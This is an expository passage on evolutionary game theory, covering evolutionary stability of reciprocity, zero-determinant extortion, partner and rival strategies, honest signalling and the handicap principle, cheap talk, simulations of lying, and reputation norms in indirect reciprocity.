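Mistakes can restore strict stability, as Robert Boyd showed in 1989. They create situations that would otherwise never arise, so differences in how strategies respond to those situations begin to affect payoffs. For example, a mutant that always cooperates behaves identically to a population of win-stay lose-shift players if nobody makes mistakes. But if the mutant's partner defects by accident, the partner earns 3 and keeps defecting. At w = 0.9, the mutant expects to lose 10 from that point on. A win-stay lose-shift player in the same position would lose 1 and then recover, for an expected total of 15.2. Selection therefore acts against unconditional cooperators, whose numbers would otherwise change only by drift.

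But if mistakes are rare, the disadvantage is small, and chance can still outweigh it in a population of modest size. García and van Veelen point to simulations by Kristian Lindgren in which cooperation and defection alternated even though players occasionally made mistakes.

The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak compared strategies by the size of the invasion they can repel. They argued in the 1990s that when the future matters enough, strategies that never defect first but do retaliate can withstand the largest invasions. In the example, tit-for-tat needs only 5.6% of the population to outperform defectors at w = 0.9, so it can repel an invasion of up to 94%. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) extends this approach to patient players who make occasional mistakes and to invasions by several strategies at once. A strategy cannot repel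 large invasions of every kind if some sequence of moves can permanently prevent two of its users from returning to full cooperation. Results like these suggest that cooperation is more likely to last than defection, but a population that can repel a large invasion by defectors can still drift slowly towards leniency.

A little assortment makes cooperation both easier to start and harder to undermine. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) found that simulated populations defected more often than they cooperated with repetition alone, but that adding a little population structure produced high levels of cooperation. The worked example shows the same effect if individuals meet their own type with probability r and otherwise meet someone at random. Rare defectors then earn (1 − r)(3 + 27y), because they sometimes meet each other. At r = 0.1,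 defectors can invade only once the share of unconditional cooperators reaches 71%, compared with 63% without assortment. At r = 1/3 they can never invade, even if everyone else cooperates unconditionally, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Assortment also lets clusters of tit-for-tat players invade defectors without a harmless variant having to spread first.

A more basic objection, which André makes in *Evolutionary parsimony*, is that selection through neutral mutants is largely a theoretical artifact, because two real strategies will seldom have exactly the same effect on reproduction. He also doubts that evolution could reach most of the equilibria that the folk theorem allows. Small mutations are more common than large ones, so he assumes that when several mutants could invade, the one that needs the least change always arrives first. Cooperating only in odd-numbered rounds, for example,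 requires a way to count rounds. If the ancestors don't count, a simpler mutant could get any advantage that counting would bring, so the pattern never evolves.

André's argument rules out many strategies, but removing the ties between strategies does not necessarily help reciprocity. Tit-for-tat needs a way to retaliate, which it never uses against other tit-for-tat players. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) subtracts a small amount from an automaton's payoff for each internal state. Unconditional cooperation, which needs only one state, then does strictly better than tit-for-tat in a population of tit-for-tat players, so selection favours leniency. Any cooperative strategy that remains neutrally stable must open with at least one defection, so that it uses all its states. Always defect becomes the only ESS. If the penalty per state is very small, though, chance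 can still carry slightly inferior mutants to high frequencies, and populations again move in and out of cooperation.

How often a population visits an equilibrium also depends on how often mutation produces it. In *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) classified all the equilibria among strategies that respond only to the other player's last move. They then simulated imitation in a donation game with a third option, a smaller favour that requires less of the giver. Equilibria were common if random mutation often produced them and they were hard to invade. Those in which players used only one or two of the three actions with each other were produced most often and were the hardest to invade.

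### Extortion

In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that let one player fix a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other does. They called these zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof where the determinant of a matrix is zero. A player using an extortionate strategy of this kind can ensure that its gain over the payoff for mutual defection is, for example, twice its opponent's, while the opponent's best response is to cooperate in every round.

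We can build one for the donation game. Let the extortioner cooperate with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates and never after the other player defects. In a very long game, if the opponent cooperates in a fraction f of the rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 5f/7 of them. Their average payoffs are:

Extortioner: 3f − 5f/7 = 16f/7  
Opponent: 3(5f/7) − f = 8f/7

The extortioner always gets exactly twice the opponent's payoff. The opponent earns more by cooperating more often, but the extortioner gains twice as much from each increase. If the opponent always cooperates, it gets about 1.14 a round and the extortioner gets about 2.29, whereas each would get 2 if both always cooperated.

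Extortion is less successful when a whole population adopts it. When two extortioners meet, each cooperates only 5/7 as often as the other, so cooperation dies out and both end up with 0. An unconditional cooperator among them would get 1.14 a round and spread. Hilbe and colleagues describe extortion as a catalyst because extortioners can drift into a population of defectors, where they do as well as the defectors, and once they are common they make cooperation worthwhile for others. Evolution then tends to favour generous strategies, which offer full cooperation but accept less than their opponent gets when cooperation fails.

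### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues sort most of the well-known strategies into partners and rivals. A partner never defects first. It aims for the payoff from mutual cooperation and punishes an opponent who doesn't cooperate, so that nobody can gain by exploiting it. A rival never cooperates first and aims to earn at least as much as any opponent. When w is high and the benefit is large enough, the partners include tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. The rivals include always defect and the extortioners. Always cooperate and tit-for-two-tats are neither, since they never earn more than their opponent and allow themselves to earn less.

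Very few possible strategies exactly meet the definition of a partner or a rival. Among strategies that respond only to the other player's last move, a partner must always cooperate after cooperation and a rival must always defect after defection, so a strategy picked at random has probability zero of being either. Simulated populations still spend a disproportionate amount of time close to these two groups.

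Partners do best when populations are large, games are long, help brings a high benefit, and errors are rare, while rivals do best in small populations and short games. Population size matters because selection favors players who earn more than others in their population. In a population of two, a defector at w = 0.9 earns 3 from a tit-for-tat player, who loses 1, so selection favors the defector even though two tit-for-tat players would have earned 20 each. In a large population, a rival gains nothing from harming one partner while thousands of other pairs cooperate. Game length matters because no partner strategies exist when w is too low.

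Partners do not need a long memory. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) identifies which strategies are partners when a player remembers a fixed number of its opponent's past moves. These strategies sustain cooperation in equilibrium even when the opponent remembers further back.

### How people respond to extortion and unequal power

Hilbe and colleagues review two experiments in which people unknowingly played against a computer program that used either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortionate program outscored every human it met, but the generous program earned more on average because people refused to cooperate fully with the extortioner. Cooperating more would have raised their own earnings, but they would have had to accept an unequal split. When people knew they were playing a computer, they cooperated equally with both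 programs. Their earlier refusal therefore seems to have come from a dislike of unfair treatment by another person, which the model of extortion does not include.

Extortion can still appear when people delegate it. In an experiment modelled on climate negotiations, participants who were not extortionate themselves might vote for representatives who were.

In a further experiment, every ten rounds a randomly chosen participant could replace a co-player with someone who had been sitting out, and the replaced player earned nothing while inactive. Participants with this power learned to make their co-players cooperate while cooperating much less themselves. The donation game's payoffs had not changed, but the weaker player could no longer punish defection without risking exclusion. A high rate of cooperation on one side of a relationship is therefore not evidence of reciprocity.

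### When payoffs evolve as well

All of this treats b and c as fixed, although in nature the size of a favour can evolve too. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014), by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, allows mutations to change both the strategies and the payoffs. If larger benefits come only at a larger cost, evolution often destroys cooperation. The average payoff can fall even while the reward for mutual cooperation rises.

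Two donation games show how this can happen. Suppose favours become larger, so that b rises from 3 to 5 and c from 1 to 2.5. Mutual cooperation now gives each player 2.5 a round instead of 2, but c/b has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. At w = 0.45, tit-for-tat could resist defectors before the change but not after it, so a population that could have earned 2 a round may end up with nothing. Even at w = 0.9, the share of unconditional cooperators above which defectors can invade drops from 63% to 44%.

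Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy evolutionarily robust if no mutant is more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone, which is a probability of 1/N in a population of N. Hilbe and colleagues report that in large populations and very long games, all partner strategies are robust, but so are some rival strategies that defect against copies of themselves and some strategies that take turns cooperating. Cooperation therefore always competes with other robust outcomes, and a change in payoffs can shift the balance between them.

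*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) reports a result much more favourable to cooperation. Individuals in its simulations choose each move based on the outcome of the last one or two rounds. They copy others who have done better and occasionally switch to a random new strategy. In the donation game, populations of 100 with rare mutation often remained stuck in defection, but populations of 1,000 in which 1% of individuals mutated at each step reached almost full cooperation. Large populations did so even when the cost of helping was 99.7% of the benefit, whereas cooperation in earlier studies had generally required a low cost relative to the benefit.

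Nowak traces the difference to leniency. Populations usually lose cooperation when drift makes reciprocators too forgiving. In a large population, a steady supply of mutants maintains a mixture of strategies that slows this drift. It also shortens periods of defection, because new reciprocators appear more often. The mixture could slow drift as in the three-strategy example, where each small outbreak of defectors removes unconditional cooperators and leaves more tit-for-tat players behind. In populations of 1,000 under strong selection, cooperation prevailed with mutation rates between about 0.5% and 5%. More mutation than that did not help, because new strategies arrived faster than selection could sort them. Below 0.01%, the population spent more time defecting than cooperating.

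These results differ mainly because they start from different assumptions:

| | Payoffs | What a strategy can respond to | New strategies | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| García and van Veelen | Fixed | Any history | 1 individual in 10,000 per generation | Endless cycles |
| *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* | Evolve | The last round | One mutant against a resident population | Cooperation often collapses |
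| Nowak | Fixed | The last one or two rounds | 1 individual in 100 per step | Lasting cooperation in large populations |

The first and third results differ in mutation rate by a factor of 100, but not in population size, since both include populations of about 1,000. Nowak's players also make occasional mistakes, play very long games, and draw on a restricted set of strategies. Their mutations favour near-certain responses, such as almost always cooperating after mutual cooperation. When he removed that bias, far fewer games reached the maximum payoff. García and van Veelen's players make no mistakes and can evolve strategies of any complexity, which gives mutants more ways to look harmless. Nowak accepts that cooperation is never fully stable. His result concerns how much of the time a population cooperates, so it does not contradict the theorem.

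His simulations do not settle the dispute over evolving payoffs either, because he holds b and c fixed in each run. They do suggest that the cost of helping could rise considerably before cooperation failed in a large and varied population. Testing this would require letting the payoffs evolve in populations that are as large as his and produce as many new strategies.

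## When an honest signal pays within a single exchange

Direct reciprocity works only if the two parties may meet again, because a cheat can lose only help that would have come later. Honesty can sometimes benefit the sender even if the parties never meet again. If two strangers both want to reach the same mountain hut and only one knows the path, that one gains nothing by lying about it. In harder cases, where the sender could gain by deceiving the receiver, honesty depends on how far their interests differ and on what the sender would lose by the act of lying itself.

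### How signals acquire a meaning

A signal must mean something before it can be honest. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis asked how signals could acquire meanings among individuals who had no language to agree on them with. In his signalling game, a sender sees which of two states holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Each state has one right act, and both players score 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

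Two codes work perfectly, one the reverse of the other. Suppose the states are equally likely, a share x of senders use the first code and the rest use the reverse, and a share y of receivers read signals by the first code. A sender using the first code succeeds with probability y, and one using the reverse succeeds with probability 1 − y. The replicator equation gives:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)  
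dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

When x and y are both 1/2, the signals mean nothing and everyone does equally well. This balance is unstable, because the first code takes over completely if x + y is even slightly above 1, and the reverse code does if it is below 1. Chance determines what the signals mean, and selection then spreads that meaning to everyone. Catteeuw and Manderick, in *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, review studies in which perfect communication emerged from random behaviour in this way, through both evolution and simple learning.

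Shared interests do not guarantee that a shared code will evolve, though. If one state holds 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores the signals and always chooses the act for that state is right 90% of the time. Following the signals does better only if more than 90% of senders already use the same code. If senders start out divided between codes, receivers who ignore them spread, and senders then gain nothing by using any code.

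Larger codes can get stuck before they become perfect, which game theorists call partial pooling. In one example with three equally likely states (A, B and C), three signals and three acts, senders use the first signal for both A and B, and use the other two interchangeably for C. Receivers answer the first signal sometimes with the act for A and sometimes with the act for B, and they answer the other two with the act for C. They choose the right act two times in three. A sender who tried the third signal for B would always get the wrong act, and a receiver who answered the third signal with the act for B would always be wrong too. To reach a perfect code, both sides would have to change together.

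### The handicap principle

A hungry chick and a well-fed chick both want the same worm, but the parent would rather give it to the hungry one. If begging has no drawback, the fed chick begs just as loudly, and the parent has no reason to listen to either.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, proposed in 1975, holds that signals stay honest under such conflicts because they burden the signaller. A peacock's long tail makes it harder to escape from predators, so only the fittest males can survive with the longest tails, and females can judge males by them. The economist Michael Spence had similarly argued in 1973 that employers can treat a university degree as evidence of ability if earning one is harder for less able people. Many biologists doubted Zahavi's idea until Alan Grafen showed in 1990 that a mathematical model could support it.

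Maynard Smith's version, from 1991, is the simplest. He called it the Sir Philip Sidney game, after the Elizabethan soldier who, fatally wounded, supposedly gave his water to another man whose need was greater. Suppose one of two brothers has some water. The other gains 0.8 from it if he is in need and 0.2 if he is not, and the owner loses 0.2 by giving it away. By Hamilton's rule, the owner should give it away if half his brother's gain is more than his own loss. Half of 0.8 is 0.4, so he should give the water to a needy brother, but half of 0.2 is only 0.1, so he should otherwise keep it. But the owner cannot see whether his brother is in need.

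Now let asking for the water cost 0.3. If the owner gives whenever his brother asks, the brother's own payoff is:

| | In need | Not in need |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and receive the water | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

Only a brother in need asks, so the owner can trust the request. This holds as long as the asker loses between 0.2 and 0.8 by asking. Since each brother also has a stake in the other's survival, the asker should subtract half of the owner's loss from his own gain, which moves the limits to 0.1 and 0.7. Kinship lowers the loss needed to keep requests honest, but it does not remove the temptation to lie. If asking involved no loss, a brother who was not in need would still gain 0.1 by asking.

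### What a cheat would pay

The signal in this example is reliable because of what it would cost a brother who lied. Although the cost here is the same for everyone, honest senders don't need to bear it. Suppose that asking cost a needy brother nothing and still cost the other 0.3. The needy brother would gain the full 0.8, the other would still lose 0.1 by asking, and the signal would be just as reliable.

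Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call Zahavi's idea erroneous and trace how it became the leading explanation of honest signals. Zahavi had claimed that male ornaments are handicaps that serve to demonstrate quality, and that their cost was not just a side effect of signalling. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, argue that the potential cost of cheating maintains honesty, so an honest signal may have a low cost. The cost of a signal can depend on the sender's condition, as in Spence's example, where a degree takes more effort for less able people. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) state this conclusion in their title, *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*.

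Many bacteria release a chemical signal and begin a joint activity once enough of it has built up, which biologists call quorum sensing. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* models this process. In the model, cooperating cells give off a baseline signal with no extra loss of fitness, while a cell that signals without cooperating loses fitness by making the signal. Mutation could turn any cell into a false signaller at any time, but false signallers appeared only when signalling and responding both reduced fitness very little, and even then they were extremely rare. Where they did appear, cooperation declined.

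The difference between the two theories affects what biologists should measure. What honest senders lose by signalling doesn't show whether that loss keeps them honest or whether they could gain by lying. Biologists need to measure what a sender would lose by lying. Because such lies are rare, an experimenter might have to make a well-fed chick beg as hard as a starving one. Attempts to measure what chicks lose by begging have found far smaller losses than the handicap principle seems to require, though the value of the food is hard to estimate. Under the trade-off theory, begging can be honest even if hungry chicks lose little by it, as long as fed chicks would be worse off overall if they exaggerated.

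Similar doubts apply to stotting, in which a gazelle that has noticed a predator jumps up and down in place. The predator may learn from the display that the gazelle has seen it and is fast enough to escape, which spares both animals a pointless chase. Zahavi counted stotting as a handicap, but Maynard Smith found it hard to see how it could be one. A fast gazelle may lose very little by jumping. The signal is still honest if a slow gazelle could not jump as well or would lose too much of its head start by trying.

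### Stable honesty that evolution seldom reaches

Even when lying does not pay, honest signalling may never evolve. Suppose that the second brother is in need half the time. There is then a simpler arrangement in which nobody asks and the owner always gives away the water. Counting each brother's own payoff plus half of the other's, and comparing both arrangements with never giving, the averages are:

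| | Brother without water | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask, always give | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Ask only when in need, give only when asked | 0.20 | 0.025 |

Both arrangements are Nash equilibria, but both brothers do worse with the honest signal. The owner keeps his water when his brother doesn't need it, but the cost of asking outweighs that benefit. If asking cost less than 0.2, the owner would do better with honest signalling, although his brother would still prefer to receive the water every time.

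Catteeuw and Manderick tested how much this matters in a population of 100 simulated learners. Each learner kept a running average of what every action had earned and usually chose the one with the highest average, but picked at random 1% of the time. They played a version of the Sir Philip Sidney game. Without help, a needy sender dies and a healthy sender survives with probability 0.8. Helping lowers the donor's chance of survival from 1 to 0.8. The signal's cost is the fraction by which signalling reduces the sender's chance of survival.

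For full siblings, honest signalling in this version is stable at any cost between 0.1 and 0.6. But Catteeuw and Manderick saw it emerge in only a small part of the range of costs and relatedness that make it stable, around a cost of 0.15 and a relatedness of 0.24. In much of the rest, the learners stopped signalling and always donated. Honest signalling never emerged where another equilibrium was better for at least one player and worse for neither. It emerged reliably only where it was the single equilibrium that no other improved on in this way. In 2010, Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman had similarly found, using the replicator equation, that honest signalling often had a much smaller basin of attraction than its rivals, meaning that fewer starting mixes of strategies led to it.

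The simulations also produced partial honesty where full honesty was unstable. At a cost of 0.1 and a relatedness of 0.25, needy senders almost always signalled, healthy senders bluffed about half the time, and receivers still donated in response to about 90% of signals. The learners were more dishonest and more trusting than an exact calculation predicts. In the game's mixed equilibrium, healthy senders bluff only about 16% of the time and receivers donate in response to about 62% of signals. In both the theory and the simulations, a signal can remain useful while some senders abuse it.

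At a cost of 0.05, bluffing peaked at a relatedness of about 0.3, then fell as the players became less closely related, even though their conflict of interest grew. More distant relatives have less reason to donate, so they tolerate less bluffing. Below a relatedness of about 0.21, donating brought no net benefit, and communication stopped.

### Cheap talk

Most statements are free to make. Economists call them cheap talk if they also bind no one and cannot be checked at the time. Since lying is free too, the sender's honesty depends on whether they want the receiver to know the truth.

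Cheap talk works in the game with two hunting methods, where partners succeed only if they choose the same one, because a hunter who announces the good method and expects to be believed does best by using it. In the one-shot donation game, a player who promises to cooperate benefits if the other player believes it, but still does better by defecting, so the other player has no reason to believe the promise.

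Many real cases fall between these two. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed them in 1982 with a model in which an expert knows some quantity and advises a decision-maker, but wants a somewhat higher decision than the decision-maker does. The expert cannot credibly report the exact quantity, because if the decision-maker took reports at face value, the expert would exaggerate. But the expert can credibly name a broad range. The closer their interests are, the more ranges the expert can distinguish, and when their interests are too far apart, no information gets through. The model also always has an equilibrium in which the expert's advice is uninformative and the decision-maker ignores it.

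For example, suppose the quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the expert wants a decision 0.05 above the true value. The expert can then use at most three messages: "low" for values below 0.13, "middle" for values from there up to 0.47, and "high" for the rest. The decision-maker responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An expert who sees 0.30 would like a decision of 0.35. Saying "middle" produces 0.30, which is much closer to 0.35 than the 0.73 that "high" would produce. The messages stay honest because they are vague enough that even the smallest lie would move the decision too far to benefit the expert. If the expert wanted a decision 0.25 or more above the true value, not even two messages would work.

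### Four kinds of lie

Crawford and Sobel's expert and decision-maker reach an equilibrium by reasoning. Researchers have studied what happens when people imitate one another instead, using a sender-receiver game that Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy designed for experiments. The sender rolls a die in private and tells the receiver the result, truthfully or not. The receiver then guesses the roll. A right guess gives both players 0, and a wrong guess gives the sender s and the receiver v, either of which may be negative.

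A receiver who believes the message repeats the number, and one who disbelieves it picks one of the other five at random. If the sender lied, that random pick is still wrong four times in five. The payoffs, with the sender's first, are therefore:

| | Believe | Disbelieve |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0, 0 | s, v |
| Lie | s, v | 4s/5, 4v/5 |

The signs of s and v define four kinds of lie. In *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019), Capraro, Perc and Vilone simulated all four among 500 or more players who met at random. Each player acted as both sender and receiver, with a strategy for each role, and tended to copy players who had earned more.

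| Kind of lie | If the receiver believes it | Result of the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | Both lose | Everyone tells the truth and believes |
| Black | Sender gains, receiver loses | Most lie, most disbelieve |
| Altruistic white | Sender loses, receiver gains | Most lie, most disbelieve |
| Pareto white | Both gain | Anything from no lying to all lying, depending on s and v |

Truth-telling and belief in what others say evolved together only when lies were spiteful. In that case both players want the receiver to guess right, as in Lewis's game, so the sender had no reason to mislead the receiver. Universal lying and disbelief is also an equilibrium there, but it leaves both players worse off, and the simulated players never settled on it.

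Altruistic white lies can evolve here even though they hurt the sender. The receiver benefits from a wrong guess and can guarantee one by disbelieving a truthful sender. Once receivers disbelieve, the sender does better by lying, because the receiver's random pick will then be right one time in five.

Black lies are the kind that most people have in mind when they worry about dishonesty. The game then has only one equilibrium, and we can find it by asking when each player is indifferent. If receivers believe with probability y, a sender expects (1 − y)s from the truth and ys + (1 − y)(4s/5) from a lie. These are equal when:

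y = (1 − y)/5, so y = 1/6

The same calculation for receivers shows that senders must tell the truth with probability 1/6. Neither answer depends on s or v, so raising the harm of a lie would not make senders more honest.

A sender who reports a die roll truthfully one time in six, and otherwise chooses evenly among the other five numbers, gives the receiver no information. Suppose the roll is a 4. The sender reports 4 with probability 1/6 and each of the other numbers with probability 5/6 × 1/5 = 1/6. Every message is equally likely whatever the roll, so the receiver would do just as well by ignoring the sender and guessing. This is Crawford and Sobel's babbling equilibrium in another form.

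The simulated populations did not settle exactly there. When believing a lie lost the receiver 0.5 and the sender's gain was not very small, receivers almost never believed messages, and the share of liars rose from about 90% to nearly 100% as the sender's gain increased. If everybody lies, a message still contains a little information because it rules out one number, so receivers who disbelieve it are right one time in five instead of one in six.

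In one strange exception, when the sender's gain from a black lie was only about 0.01, players who lied but believed others took over almost completely. The starting conditions probably explain this. At first, half the messages are true, so believers are wrong half the time and disbelievers are wrong 90% of the time. Disbelievers can therefore die out before lying becomes common. Lying then spreads slowly through a population of believers, and disbelief can't return because players can only copy one another.

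### Lying among neighbours and in groups

Assortment helps cooperators by letting them meet one another, and it might help honest senders too. Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2020), in *Lying on networks*, repeated their simulations with players on a ring, each linked to the nearest four, and on small-world networks, which add a few random long-distance links to the ring. In one case, a black lie raised the sender's payoff by 0.2 and lowered the receiver's by 1. Honest believers vanished when players met at random, but made up about 10% on the ring and up to nearly 20% on one of the small-world networks. Lying disbelievers fell from 80% to about 50%.

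The improvement was limited. Lying believers, who both deceive others and fall for deception, more than doubled from about 15%. Across the full range of payoffs, black lies became less common only when the sender gained less than the receiver lost, and the effect was weaker on the ring than on the small-world networks. Some lies that benefit both sides also became more common on networks. With gains of 0.6 for the sender and 0.4 for the receiver, lying believers rose from just under 80% of the population to almost all of it.

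These percentages show how often each strategy took over a whole population, because Capraro and colleagues found that every run ended with all players using the same strategy. A figure of 10% honest believers therefore means that about one run in ten ended with only honest believers, not that a few of them lived among liars. Such a population could last only because the model never produced another liar. In the example, a single new liar would earn 0.2 each time it sent a message, while the honest believers around it earned nothing.

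Many lies also reach several people at once. In *Evolution of honesty in higher-order social networks*, Kumar, Chowdhary and colleagues (2021) made each receiver's payoff also depend on how many others were fooled. For example, a false rumour that draws a crowd during an epidemic can harm people who never believed it. In one set of simulations, the sender gained 0.2 from a believed lie and the receiver lost 0.3. As more of the others were fooled, fooled receivers lost up to a further 0.25 and the rest gained up to 0.25. Receivers who weren't fooled might gain this way if rumours sent their competitors to the wrong shop.

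With these payoffs, honest believers reached almost 70% of the population when 500 players formed overlapping groups of four around a ring. They almost disappeared when the groups on the ring had ten or more members, or when everyone formed one large group. Kumar and colleagues then built four networks from records of face-to-face contact. Honest believers made up about 17% of the population in a primary school, 30% in a high school, 32% in an office and over 60% at a conference. Small groups seem to help honesty, but the chosen payoffs also helped by making it especially damaging to be fooled. Other group payoffs strengthened the network's effect or removed it.

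### When one side must be wrong

A harmless butterfly that looks like a poisonous one benefits only if it fools birds, and the birds benefit only if it doesn't. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) models such complete conflicts with a coin toss. The sender reports heads or tails, and the receiver guesses the result. The receiver wins if the guess is right, and otherwise the sender wins. Unlike in the die game, players keep the same role throughout and copy only others in that role.

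Let x be the share of senders who tell the truth and y the share of receivers who believe. If both roles have the same amount at stake, then with a suitable unit of time:

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(2y − 1)  
dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

These are the equations for Lewis's game with one minus sign added. When interests coincide, truth-telling and belief reinforce each other until a code is established. When interests conflict, belief favors lying, lying favors disbelief, disbelief makes truth-telling the better way to deceive, and truth-telling restores belief. The population circles endlessly around the point where half the senders lie and half the receivers believe.

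In finite populations, however, chance pushes the cycles off course until one strategy has taken over in each role, and the average time this takes grows only in proportion to population size. Vieira and Fontanari also found that the role with more at stake, meaning a larger difference between winning and losing, is more likely to lose. Its members copy successful peers faster, so they tend to settle on a single strategy first. Members of the other role are still using both of their strategies and can adopt whichever one exploits that choice.

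If senders have more at stake, receivers become almost certain to win as the population grows. Starting from an even mix, about half the runs end with truth-tellers and believers, and the rest with liars and disbelievers. Receivers do equally well in both cases, because someone who always lies about a coin toss is as informative as someone who never lies.

Neither outcome would last if new strategies arose. Vieira and Fontanari's stability analysis shows that liars can invade a population of truth-tellers and believers, but their simulations include no mutation that could introduce liars. Regular mutation would restart the cycle. The model also leaves out any dislike of lying and any later interactions in which a liar might suffer for it, so nothing offsets a sender's gain from a successful lie.

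## How reputation supports helping and truth-telling

A cheat who never meets the same partner twice can still suffer if other people hear about the cheating. Indirect reciprocity, in which third parties reward a good reputation, could therefore explain why people help strangers they will never meet again. But it requires more information than direct reciprocity, and people must get it from others, who may be mistaken or lying.

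### From an act to a third party's response

Suppose Ann can help Ben at some cost to herself. Indirect reciprocity then works in four steps:

1. Ann either helps Ben or refuses.
2. Carl sees what she does and judges her good or bad.
3. Carl tells other people, including Dora.
4. Dora later meets Ann and uses Carl's report to decide whether to help her.

Dora has never dealt with Ann and may never need her help, but she has a reason to help Ann anyway, because other people will judge Dora in turn. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) separates the decision of how to treat someone with a given reputation from the decision of how to assess what someone else has done. Modellers call a pair of rules, one for each decision, a social norm. They usually allow just two reputations, good and bad.

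Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who modelled the process in 1998, gave a simple condition for it to work. Let q now stand for the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. Discriminators refuse to help known defectors and help everyone else, including strangers. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* sets out the payoffs for any prisoner's dilemma, and in the donation game they become, for the player choosing the row:

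| | Against a discriminator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | b − c | −c(1 − q) |
| Defector | b(1 − q) | 0 |

Discriminators resist defectors when b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to:

q > c/b

This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule and the condition for repeated meetings, with q in place of r or w. With b = 3 and c = 1, donors must know the recipient's reputation more than a third of the time for helping to be stable. At q = 0.8, in a population of discriminators, a discriminator averages a payoff of 2 and a defector averages 0.6. A population of defectors is also stable, because discriminators who meet others at random do better than defectors only when they make up more than 12.5% of the population.

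The threshold depends on treating people as either good or bad. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* lets both reputations and the amount of help vary by degree. In that model, incomplete information mainly affects how the population converges to a steady state, not whether cooperation is stable.

*Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* lists more than a dozen experiments in which people helped those who had helped others, and notes that online buyers pay attention to sellers' reputations.

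### Image scoring, standing and the leading eight

The condition on q assumes that people refuse to help defectors. Whether they do depends on how observers judge the refusal. Under image scoring, the norm in Nowak and Sigmund's model, helping always earns a good reputation and refusing always earns a bad one, so someone who refuses to help a defector loses their own good reputation. Under standing, a norm the economist Robert Sugden described in 1986, refusing to help is wrong only if the recipient has a good reputation.

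We can compare norms by calculating the value of a good reputation. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculate that it is worth exactly b, the benefit of being helped once, if donors help only recipients with good reputations and observers ignore the donor's previous reputation. This is because a reputation then lasts until its owner next acts as a donor, and on average a person is a recipient once before then.

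*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* defines four norms of this kind. All four approve of helping a good recipient and condemn refusing one, but they differ over bad recipients. The last column gives the donor's net gain from helping a bad recipient instead of refusing, with b = 3 and c = 1, when everyone knows everyone's reputation and nobody makes mistakes:

| Norm | Verdict on helping a bad recipient | Verdict on refusing a bad recipient | Net gain from helping |
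|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 2 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | −1 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | −1 |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | −4 |

Under image scoring, donors do better by helping even defectors, because helping lowers their payoff by c = 1 but preserves a good reputation worth b = 3. If all donors do this, defectors lose nothing by having a bad reputation, and cooperation fails. Under generous scoring, a more lenient version, observers overlook some refusals at random. If they overlook two thirds of them, a donor who refuses saves 1 but has a one in three chance of losing a reputation worth 3, so helping and refusing give the same average payoff. In general, this happens when observers make no mistakes and overlook a share 1 − c/b of refusals, which is also the limit on forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat. Glynatsi and colleagues show that in a population using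 generous scoring, every strategy earns the same payoff as the residents. Generous scoring is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), and other strategies can drift in.

Shunning has a different weakness. A good donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad whatever he does. If observers assign the wrong reputation with probability μ, and a share h of people are good, the share in the next round is (1 − μ)h + μ(1 − h). This share stays constant only when h is one half. So even very rare mistakes eventually leave half the population with a bad reputation, and donors help only half the time.

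To find out which norms avoid these problems, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the norms whose verdicts can depend on the donor's act, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation. There are 4,096 combinations of such assessment rules with action rules. Eight of them, now known as the leading eight, produce almost full cooperation and resist every rare mutant when errors are rare and everyone agrees on reputations. They share four principles:

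- Good donors help good recipients and stay good.
- Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor may refuse a bad recipient and stay good.
- A bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient.

These leave three verdicts open, each of which can go either way, which is why there are eight norms:

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient |
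|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| Consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Good |
| Fourth norm (unnamed) | Good | Bad | Good |
| Fifth norm (unnamed) | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Staying | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad |

A bad donor should help a bad recipient only under the first two norms, where the donor can become good only by helping.

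When errors are vanishingly rare and people care about later rounds as much as the present one, all eight are stable whenever b exceeds c. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that if people give less weight to the future, that weight must exceed c/b for the eight to be stable. This again matches the condition for direct reciprocity.

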